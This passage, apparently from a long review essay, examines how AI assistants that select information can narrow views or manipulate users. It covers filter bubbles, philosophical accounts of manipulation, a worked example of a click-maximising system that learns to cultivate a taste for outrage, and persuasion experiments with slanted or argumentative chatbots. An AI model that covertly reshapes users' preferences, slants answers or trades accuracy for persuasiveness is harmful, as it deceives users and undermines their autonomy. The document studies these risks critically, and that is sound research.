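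Bubbles also make people too confident. Nguyen borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which someone looks through a stack of identical newspapers and treats each copy as further evidence for the headline. Agreement among friends chosen because they believe in the paleo diet is hardly better evidence that the diet works. A user who picks an assistant because it shares their politics learns very little when it agrees with them.

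Sharma and colleagues tested whether searching by conversation makes people look for information that agrees with their views. In the first experiment, 115 people researched universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or the cancellation of student debt, and then wrote a short essay. Some used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot, with or without links to its sources. Every system drew on the same collection for each topic, with 18 documents in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. The people who used a chatbot asked more biased questions than those who used the search page. In the second experiment, with 213 people, the researchers set the chatbot to express an opinion, and the bias became worse when that opinion matched the user's.

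The documents were balanced, so one-sided sources can't explain the first result. People seem to reveal and pursue their existing views more when they can converse, so a developer can't prevent narrowing just by balancing what the assistant reads. However, the experiment dates from 2023, the era of Bing Chat and Google Bard. It covered three American controversies, and participants couldn't use other tools, though they could at home.

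The later findings that Hall reports are mixed, with some suggesting that people prefer like-minded chatbots and others that they prefer neutral answers. People may value neutrality in a test and still not choose a neutral assistant for everyday use.

### When narrowing costs nothing

Lazar and colleagues think fears of filter bubbles are likely to remain exaggerated. They argue that people can already choose to stay within a narrow set of views, but most do not. They add that users can ask an assistant for variety in plain words, and that policy can forbid pathological designs. Earlier research reviewed by Sharma and colleagues partly supports them. Some studies found less selective reading than the theory of filter bubbles predicts, and some people actively look for opposing views.

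People formed their present habits while avoiding opposing views took effort. Someone who wants to avoid those views has to mute accounts, ignore links from colleagues and accept a smaller supply of books and films. With an assistant, one sentence could set up the filtering indefinitely, and a model could write replacements for whatever it removed. Making avoidance easier will change little if people read broadly because they like to, but it could change a great deal if they do so because avoidance takes effort. We can't tell which explanation is right from how people behave today.

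Most people ignore the controls that platforms already offer, so most would probably never write that one sentence either and would keep the default. For them, Lazar and colleagues' reply holds as long as the default is broad, and the main danger is an assistant that agrees with them without being asked, like the one in Sharma and colleagues' second experiment. The reply is much weaker for the minority who have always wanted to shut out other views and would now find it easy.

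### A community that keeps the world out

Some writers on AI treat this minority as the hardest case. They imagine a strict congregation in the distant future that still believes the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. Its AI assistants remove anything that might cause doubt, write novels as gripping as secular bestsellers, teach the children advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and alert parents to worrying messages. Isolation used to mean lost jobs and dull entertainment for such communities, and some young people left. In this future, AI does most of the work and provides the entertainment, so leaving brings few material benefits. If medicine also extended lives enormously, the same elders could remain in charge for centuries.

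The members may have good reasons for wanting a filter. If outsiders use AI to produce addictive media and persuasion tailored to each person, unfiltered exposure could be dangerous. But someone who regards the evidence for evolution as manipulation will want the filter to remove that evidence too.

Careful thought might not lead the members to choose the truth. Many people would rather keep a belief central to their identity than believe whatever they would believe if better informed, and they might replace an assistant that told them their faith was mistaken. This is a problem for anyone who wants assistants to serve considered preferences. Such preferences are defined partly by adequate information, but these people have considered whether to become better informed and decided against it.

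An honest chatbot from outside might eventually show a curious member what the congregation has left out. But if the congregation also teaches that outsiders lie, it is an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, and its members would distrust an honest chatbot for the same reason that other people distrust a fraudster's.

An adult who chooses to live with filtered information has a strong claim to an assistant's help. Adults may already give up newspapers or enter a monastery. The claim is strongest if they can change their minds, which requires the assistant to lift the filter on request and to admit, if asked, that it is withholding things. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives up the keys to her alcohol cupboard but can have them back with 24 hours' notice. A filter that no later request could remove would be different, because it would let a person's present wishes override all their later ones.

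When parents tell an assistant what to select for their child, the child has not chosen those values. Parents everywhere choose books and schools, and the United States lets them teach their children at home, so selection by parents isn't objectionable in itself. But autonomy includes being able to endorse beliefs as one's own, and a child who never meets an alternative has little chance to develop that ability. Nguyen adds that a person raised in an echo chamber may reason carefully and still be led further astray, so it would be unfair to expect the child to reason their way out. In the past, friends, libraries and jobs gave children some contact with other views without anyone deciding how much they were owed, but if an assistant can block that contact, someone has to decide how much to preserve.

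A developer may refuse some of this work. If a company declines to write a creationist curriculum, the parents can still write one themselves. OpenAI's rules let an adult explicitly ask for a one-sided account, but it is less clear how they apply when a child asks the questions and parents or church leaders have written instructions the child cannot see. One defensible policy would allow omission but not deception. The assistant could help parents teach their faith and leave evolution out of the lessons. But if a child sincerely asked, it would not claim that no scientist accepts evolution or deny that a filter exists.

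One company's refusal would have little effect if another company accepted the work, or if the congregation ran an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can modify. If the few companies that supplied nearly all capable assistants refused together, the effect would be far greater, but their refusal would resemble a law on religious upbringing that no legislature had passed. The case for leaving the decision to public institutions therefore grows stronger as the refusal becomes more effective.

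### Whether anyone may impose a balanced diet

Some defenders of public debate might want the law to require assistants to show adults opposing views. Liberals object that nobody may impose a balanced information diet on an unwilling adult. Freedom of thought includes deciding what to read, and citizens don't have to pass a test on the arguments before they vote. Joshi argues that mandatory diversity would interfere with freedom of speech and be hard to enforce. Because a user and an assistant create a conversation together, a regulator would struggle to tell which of them made it one-sided. The regulator would also have to read some of the most intimate records people keep. Joshi concludes that users must demand variety themselves, helped by transparency rules, education and tools they can adjust.

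The objection is convincing against any rule that overrides an adult's refusal. Whoever enforced the rule would have to define balance, which is also the weak point of the FTC's draft policy. If Nguyen is right, forced exposure could also backfire with members of echo chambers, the people it would most be meant to reach. And one reader usually does little harm to others. A single resident who ignores the petition barely changes the chance of a hearing.

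However, the objection applies to users who chose a narrow range of information, and many never did. A user whose assistant flatters them to keep their subscription hasn't refused to hear the other side. A broad default that users can easily switch off would respect those who object and still reach those who never expressed a wish. An assistant could likewise show every resident the council's petition once, label it as a public notice, and leave out later notices if the user asked. Reading the petition would take each resident a few seconds, and the hearing would go ahead if one in twenty signed.

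## When selecting information becomes manipulation

An assistant influences residents whether it shows them a petition or leaves it out. It therefore can't select information without influencing people, whichever values govern the selection. Those who want it to follow instructions must say how far it may go when its instructions don't cover a case, while those who want it to serve considered values, apply a developer's standard or support public debate must say when help turns into control. Steering here means shifting what a user believes, wants or does in a direction the user did not choose, whether or not anyone intends it. Manipulation is wrongful steering, and philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong.

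Some people argue that unavoidable influence can't be manipulative. A surgeon has to give an operation's 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate, or at least put one first, even though patients may be more willing to have the operation when they hear the survival rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the counterexample of a job candidate on a packed subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, an assistant has to put some argument about the cycle lane first, but that doesn't excuse a developer who sells the first place to a bicycle maker.

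### One omission with three possible causes

Suppose the shop owner asks for a short summary of the cycle lane plan before deciding whether to speak at the council meeting. The assistant gives three true points, two in favour of the lane and one about the construction timetable, but leaves out a survey showing that 40% of customers on the street arrive by car. The shop owner would see the same text whether a bicycle maker had paid for the omission, the assistant had room for only three points and ranked the survey fourth, or the system had learned, without anyone planning it, that this user clicks more on summaries that favour cycling.

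In an especially influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The paid omission fits this well, because the shop owner is likely to take the summary as complete and has no easy way to discover the payment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, similarly defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them.

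The shop owner is just as unaware of an omission made to save space. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum need not call that manipulation, since nobody intended to exploit a weakness. But by the same reasoning, they could not call the learned omission manipulation either, even though the system exploits the user's bias, because nobody intended it to.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation can be open. He borrows the case of Janice, whose father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She sees what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. An assistant could similarly tell the shop owner every morning how much missing the meeting would disappoint the neighbours. Klenk thinks theorists are drawn to secrecy because it separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Without secrecy, someone who goes along with an influence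 seems to be either persuaded or coerced, depending on whether they do so willingly. Janice's case suggests that open manipulation is also possible, because she could still have gone to New York, though she would have felt guilty.

Other philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine. Taken strictly, this means none of the three omissions is manipulation, because the shop owner reasons normally from the facts in the summary. A looser version that counted every non-rational influence would include too much, such as shocking pictures of the effects of smoking, or dressing up for an interview. Massimo Renzo offers a better version, in which manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. Robert Noggle makes a related proposal. He thinks attention goes wrong when people focus too much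 on something less relevant to their choice. A shop owner who thinks about the building timetable and never about how customers arrive has made that mistake.

These versions can explain what is wrong with an omission, but like any test of balance, they need someone to decide which facts are relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists disagree about whether to judge this by the influencer's own opinion. If so, a developer who sincerely considers parking trivial can leave it out of every summary without manipulating anyone. Otherwise, an honest mistake about parking could count as manipulation.

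Adding the survey might not solve the problem either. *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (Schuster and Lazar, 2024) distinguishes what people attend to from how much attention they give it, what kind, and for what reasons. An assistant could mention the survey in the last line of a long answer and still direct nearly all the shop owner's attention elsewhere.

Klenk's own view is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to influence someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons for that person to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. The paid omission counts as manipulation because the payment determined the content. The learned omission also counts if the system keeps whatever wins clicks, regardless of the user's reasons. The omission for space doesn't count, provided the ranking followed relevance. This account suits AI systems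 best because a critic doesn't have to prove a secret plan.

Klenk's account doesn't cover every one-sided summary, though. The two points in favour of the lane may be good reasons to support it, and a developer who favours cycling could choose them because they are. That developer would have taken care to reveal reasons for their conclusion while leaving out the reasons against it. To treat the summary as manipulation, Klenk would also have to require care about the overall balance of reasons, which brings back the dispute over relevance.

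A narrower test avoids some of these difficulties. Benn and Lazar (2022), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, consider persuasion morally suspect when it conceals a fact that might make it less effective. An assistant could safely tell the shop owner that it had room for only three points. If it admitted that a bicycle maker had paid, or that it had picked the points this user was most likely to click on, the shop owner would probably look for another source. The test therefore distinguishes leaving out points for lack of space from the other two cases without a theory of which facts are relevant. It doesn't cover Janice's father, who conceals nothing.

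### Four markers of manipulation by AI

Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation, so some writers study the features that prompt people to complain of it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses on manipulation that a system's designers never intended.

An AI system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram. If the diagram shows that the choice of news affects a user's tastes, and that those tastes affect the clicks that earn reward, the system can gain by changing the tastes. A system may still not act on the incentive, for instance because it had too little training. Examining the objective alone may also miss manipulation, since a language model that learns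 by imitating text can pick it up from novels and web pages.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, so intent in this sense doesn't require a human mind. One way to test for it is to change the consequences. If the assistant omits the survey while the omission brings extra clicks, and restores it once testers remove that advantage, the omission looks like part of a strategy rather than an accident. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in general, which is a difficulty for law as well. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies this idea of intent to the act's concern with manipulative techniques used "purposefully". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an alternative, which is to call a system manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation.

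Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues classify influence that a person notices as persuasion if the person accepts it and as coercion if not. Janice's case fits neither category well. Covertness is hard to measure, because asking users whether an assistant tried to change their minds may prompt them to answer yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

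An omission may even count as coercion. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine exerts coercive power over a user who depends on it if it hides results for its own purposes, because this limits the user's options. The shop owner can still search elsewhere, but has little reason to unless they know something is missing.

To establish harm, a tester has to compare the user with how they would have been without the system, which could mean with a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's product or no product at all. The user's earlier beliefs are a worse baseline, because an assistant that reports a council's decision changes beliefs just by informing people. Whether a shift in political opinion is harmful is also a political question. Some researchers avoid that question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but their definition would also cover a program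 that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn.

Developers can act on the four markers separately. For example, they can stop rewarding clicks without first deciding whether an incentive belongs in the definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that AI systems learn, so changing those incentives could prevent more manipulation than agreeing on a definition would.

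### Small effects on large groups

A test on one user can miss an effect that matters across a population. Suppose a million people are about to vote on a citywide plan for cycle lanes, with 490,000 in favour and 510,000 against. They all use the same assistant, and its omission of the survey leads 3% of the opponents to change their votes. That moves 15,300 votes, and the plan passes by 505,300 to 494,700. A tester who interviewed one opponent would probably have found nothing, because the omission didn't change the votes of the other 97%.

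Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation, meaning influence that is unlikely to change any particular person's behaviour but can substantially change what a group does. They think it wrongs each individual less than a method that is sure to work. They argue that manipulation involves disrespect as well as a loss of autonomy, and that an attempt with a small chance of success shows less disrespect than one that is nearly certain to succeed. Someone has only a weak complaint if a manipulator's attempt to influence them was unlikely to work and failed.

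Benn and Lazar think the main wrong is that a few people gain power over many. The influence can also damage trust between citizens, as Lazar and colleagues warned about feeds, even when it works less well than people believe. The obvious remedy, having platforms promote what is good for people to know, gives the same companies more power. Benn and Lazar were writing about targeted advertising and recommender systems, which they judged to have little effect on most individuals. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, a philosophical paper, likewise challenges the idea that people have little or no control over such influence. If conversational assistants persuade individuals more reliably, individuals will have stronger complaints of their own, in addition to the complaint about power.

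### Why manipulation might violate autonomy

The rival accounts of manipulation rely on different ideas of autonomy. If autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them, hidden influence threatens it because they can't reflect on what they don't notice. If autonomy means being able to achieve one's own aims, missing or misleading information threatens it, whether or not anyone hid anything deliberately. A third idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought it wrong to treat a person merely as a means. On this view, a manipulator operates people like devices, using any reason, good or bad, that produces the desired behaviour. Renzo adds that manipulators do this through the person's own reasoning, which is roughly what happens when the shop owner draws sensible conclusions from a summary that a bicycle maker paid for.

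The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains why manipulation is wrong. She points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person might welcome some manipulation, for example in courtship. Her first point challenges the idea that manipulation removes choice, but it is a weaker objection to the second idea of autonomy. The shop owner freely decides to stay at home on the night of the meeting, but may still fail to protect the shop because of the missing survey.

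Manipulation can also support a person's aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would probably forgive the friend but would have preferred an honest conversation. One explanation is that the manipulation is wrong to some extent, but the good it does outweighs the wrong. An assistant that used guilt to get the shop owner to a meeting they had resolved to attend might have a similar excuse, but a weaker one, because less is at stake and a plain reminder might work just as well.

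So far the user's aims have served as a fixed standard for judging the assistant, but they are much less useful for this if the assistant changes them.

### A system that changes what its user wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who wants to eat better and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may work better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her fast food, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

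Most AI training methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same. In the standard model, a function R gives the reward for each action in each situation, and the system looks for the plan with the highest total reward. Carroll and colleagues replace R with R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The same person may therefore score an action high in one state of mind and low in another, and the system's actions can change that state of mind as well as the outside world.

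A simple example shows how selecting information becomes manipulation. Suppose an assistant shows a user one story a day, either local news or outrage, and earns a point for each click. The user clicks on local news with probability 0.5 and on outrage with probability 0.4. Each outrage story it shows raises the probability for outrage by 0.02, up to a limit of 0.8, while the probability for local news stays the same.

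A system that looks only one day ahead shows local news, because the probability of a click is 0.5 for local news and 0.4 for outrage. The user never develops a taste for outrage, so the system makes the same choice every day, and the expected total over 30 days is 30 × 0.5 = 15 clicks. Suppose instead that the system plans for the whole month and shows only outrage. The probability of a click rises from 0.40 on the first day to 0.80 on day 21, which gives 12.6 expected clicks, and stays at 0.80 for the other nine days, which gives 7.2. Because the total of 19.8 is higher than 15, the system that plans ahead turns its user into someone who likes outrage.

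During the first five days, this plan loses 0.3 expected clicks compared with local news. It breaks even over 11 days and is ahead from the twelfth. The early loss would be evidence of intent in the sense described earlier, since a system that maximizes only clicks would gain nothing from it unless the user's tastes were going to change. No one has to instruct the system to create a taste for outrage, and the developer may know only that clicks went up.

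A developer could prevent this result by limiting the system to planning ten days ahead, but no planning length is always safe. Clickbait has the opposite pattern. It gets a click today but makes the user trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so a system that looks one day ahead chooses it, while one that plans further may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

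### Whose judgement of the change should count

Someone has to choose which version of the user should judge the month of outrage. For simplicity, we assume that the click probabilities also measure how highly the user rates each kind of story.

| Preferences used to judge the month | 30 days of local news | 30 days of outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had on the first day | 15 | 12 |
| Those the user had on each day | 15 | 19.8 |
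| Those the user had at the end | 15 | 24 |

The assistant made the user worse off by their first-day preferences but much better off by their final ones, because a user who now rates outrage at 0.8 applies that rating to the whole month. Recommender systems that plan ahead to maximise clicks are closest to the middle row, and the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the last row.

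An assistant that serves a user's initial preferences gains nothing by changing them, so this approach seems safest, but those preferences depend on when the user happened to start using the assistant. If the user had already spent a month on another company's feed, their initial rating for outrage would be 0.8, and the assistant would serve them outrage every day even if they later stopped liking it. A user may also hate getting what they initially wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to become a poet, but who would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he was.

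A user's final preferences have the advantage of hindsight, and people often come to understand their interests better. But judging an assistant by those preferences permits almost any influence that ends in approval. The assistant can score well by improving its selections or by making the user easier to please, and the final score doesn't show which it did.

Another proposal is that the assistant should serve the preferences the user would have developed without it. Suppose that without the assistant the user would have read local news and outrage on alternate days, starting with local news. Their rating for outrage would still have risen, reaching 0.52 by day 13. An assistant that followed this standard would show outrage every day from then on, twice as often as the user would have read it. The standard accepts whatever influence the user's surroundings would have had on them. An assistant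 also gets no credit under this standard for helping the user develop better preferences than they would have alone.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter standard. An assistant may influence its user only if every version of the user who could result from its choices would consider the plan at least as good as having no assistant. In the example, having no assistant means the month of alternating stories. The first-day user rates that month at 13.5, and the user who has come to love outrage rates it at 19.5. Replacing one day of outrage with local news raises the first-day user's rating by 0.1 but lowers the later user's by 0.3. The reverse swap lowers the first-day user's rating, so the assistant can't change the mixture in either direction. It could add a new kind of story, such as a local investigation that both would rate at 0.9.

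This protects users from most bad influence but also blocks much good influence. The user who rates outrage at 0.8 can veto a switch to more local news, even though that user wouldn't exist without the assistant, since a month of alternating stories raises the rating only to 0.7. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings the only plan everyone agrees on may be to do nothing, and they suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all. A developer could instead treat one set of preferences as correct, such as the user's considered ones, but critics could again call that paternalistic.

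The arithmetic can't settle the choice, because every number would stay the same if the system replaced outrage with long articles on the town's history that bored the user at first and later absorbed them. Most people would call the system that shows outrage manipulative and the one that shows history a good teacher. The difference has to come from facts that clicks don't record, such as whether the stories gave the user good reasons for the new interest and whether the user had agreed to the change.

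A developer can ask users whether they agree to a change in their tastes. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest asking people in advance how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking after a change whether they approve of it. A user who said yes to the history articles both times would have a weak complaint, even though the assistant changed their tastes. A user who refused outrage on the first day and approved of it a month later would have given two conflicting answers, and only the earlier one was free of the assistant's influence. That is a good reason to give it more weight, but if the assistant always followed the earlier answer, a user who turned down the history articles might never find out that they would have loved them.

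## How much an assistant can change what its user believes

In the hypothetical month of outrage, each story raised the user's taste for outrage by a fixed amount. Real people may change much less, and several experiments have measured how much people change. The size of the effect depends partly on whether the assistant chooses and orders items, slants an answer or a suggested sentence, or openly argues for a position.

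### Changing the order of a feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested selection on people's own X feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. They built a browser extension that intercepted the feed, had a language model score the political posts, and displayed the feed in a new order about three seconds later. The model scored posts for the same eight anti-democratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used, and the extension flagged any post that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up 10.6% of the average feed.

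The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used X normally for three days. For the next seven days, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added about 11 a day for another, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The next day, participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Across all groups, 74% said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

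The first result is barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. It is more believable because the opposite treatment had an opposite effect of similar size, and because short surveys inside the feed showed the same pattern. Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes with about three years of growing hostility between American partisans, but this comparison mostly reflects how slowly the national average moves. The extension cut exposure to flagged posts by 91%, yet this drastic change to the feed made only a small average difference in a week. The experiment measured feelings about opponents, which can change even if beliefs about facts or policies don't.

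For people who want assistants under the user's control, the experiment's method may matter more than its effect. The method supports Lazar and colleagues' view that software built on language models can rank a platform's posts without the platform's help, and participants didn't spend measurably less time on X. But the extension worked only in a web browser, and the team had no access to X's full stock of posts, so it took the posts it added from other participants' feeds. Outside software can reorder what a platform sends more easily than it can find what the platform left out. The same extension made some people warmer towards their opponents and others colder, so such software can serve either purpose.

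### Slanted suggestions and answers

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an early experiment with language models, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested suggestions that people had not asked for. They had 1,506 Americans write a short post about whether social media is good for society, which took about six minutes. Two thirds of them had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text and had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

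Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift in each direction was about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile. People still wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggestions. Few people noticed the slant, and only 10% of those whose assistant supported their opinion called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose assistant opposed it.

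*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants were again unaware of the bias, and the suggestions influenced them more than the same points did as ordinary text. The shift towards the assistant's position was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even among people who accepted no suggestions, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

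Answering questions is closer to what an assistant does when it selects information. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no intended slant, without telling them that it might be biased. Participants first used it to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine. Participants then acted as a mayor dividing money among four services, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the chatbot.

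Many people moved towards the chatbot's position even when it conflicted with their own party's. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats on average moved 5.7% of the budget out of education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6% and raised education by 5.0%. These are large changes for conversations that averaged about five messages, though the budget was imaginary and participants had nothing at stake. On topics that liberals usually support, the supposedly neutral chatbot also moved both parties in a liberal direction, so a developer can't assume that a model has no influence just because its instructions don't mention a side.

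The slant came mostly from framing, which doesn't require false statements. Fisher and colleagues found that the chatbots did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, but clearly differed in which aspects of the budget they discussed. The conservative chatbot emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised education and help for vulnerable residents.

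About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, but their choices shifted about as much as those of the people who didn't. This gives some reason to doubt that a warning label would protect users, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and noticing a slant is different from learning that an advertiser paid for it. People who said they knew more about AI than average were somewhat less affected in a few of the comparisons, but they may also have differed from the others in many other ways.

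A search engine can influence people without any conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people a mock results page about a disputed health topic. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had only the ordinary results. Each kind of summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so people who saw opposite summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either.

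Part of this influence may be legitimate, because an average shift in attitude could come from learning as well as steering. The gap between the two groups is more troubling, because both saw pages on the same topics and their summaries differed only in which true or plausible considerations they presented.

### When an assistant argues openly

A model told to persuade has larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved participants by 8.3 points compared with people who had no such conversation, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence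 moved them by 10.6. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people in 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. The human partners included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and could win £1,000.

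| Persuader | Shift in attitude, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The models' advantage came largely from the amount they wrote. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The models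 can therefore influence behaviour as well as survey answers, at least when very little money is involved.

These results give little support to the fear that AI persuades mainly by exploiting personal data. The 2025 study tested three methods of personalisation, using what participants had written about their views and, in the more elaborate versions, their age, gender, politics and similar details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as 1 point. The main text of the 2026 paper reports no test of personalisation. Kapoor and colleagues fear what an assistant could do with years of one person's conversations. Neither study shows this, because nine facts and a short statement of opinion reveal much less about a person.

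Training mattered more than personal data. The 2025 team built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and the assistant sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. A developer can therefore make an assistant considerably more persuasive without a detailed profile of its users or the most powerful model.

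Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system tuned in every available way would move people by 15.9 points and make inaccurate claims about 30% of the time. The errors do not seem to cause the persuasion, since telling one model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more convincing. Errors may instead accumulate when a model makes many claims.

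Users can't be relied on to catch an assistant's inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong, and they felt they had learned just as much when the claims were inaccurate. This favours having the developer enforce some standard of accuracy, because even a user with full control over an assistant can't correct errors they don't notice.

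### From a paid conversation to daily life

The researchers paid their participants, so they had a reason to read long political messages that they might otherwise have closed. Half of the conversations in the 2026 study lasted longer than 14 minutes. Few people would choose to argue with a chatbot about British policy for that long, and those who would may be unusually interested or unusually open to changing their minds. The search experiment showed people a page they had not searched for, and the writing experiments gave them a topic and a task. Only Piccardi and colleagues worked with information that participants already saw in daily life, though they too recruited volunteers and told them to use X every day.

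Arguing for a side also differs from filtering. A persuader concentrates its best points into a few minutes, and its partner can object. An assistant that leaves parking surveys out of the shop owner's news makes no argument, so the owner has nothing to object to. Its effect on any one day would probably be much smaller than 10 points, but the filtering could continue for years. The persuasion experiments can't show whether the total effect would be larger or smaller than 10 points, because they measured a strong influence over a short time.

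A 3-point rise on an agreement scale doesn't mean that 3% of people change their votes, since someone who moves from 70 to 73 still supports the policy. Among people in the 2026 study who began on the other side, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting its position, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. These percentages are closer to what matters in a referendum, but participants answered immediately after the conversation.

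### Why the effects may be small

Sceptics can accept all these findings and still doubt that assistants will change public opinion much, because persuasion fades. One month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 study, people retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their later participants, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The models' effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

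Persuasion is also limited by reach. The number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive messages are, so audience size matters more than the quality of the argument. Most people already have opinions and have little attention to spare for politics. When opponents have equally good models, their efforts may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which found no evidence that reducing posts from like-minded sources or switching to a chronological feed changed political attitudes. These results support the sceptics' view, and the experiments are closer to an assistant's daily selection than a 14-minute debate is.

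The sceptical case is convincing when people consult a chatbot occasionally alongside newspapers, television and friends, as most do today. It is less convincing when someone gets most of their information through one assistant, because the fading of its influence and the competition from other sources would then work differently.

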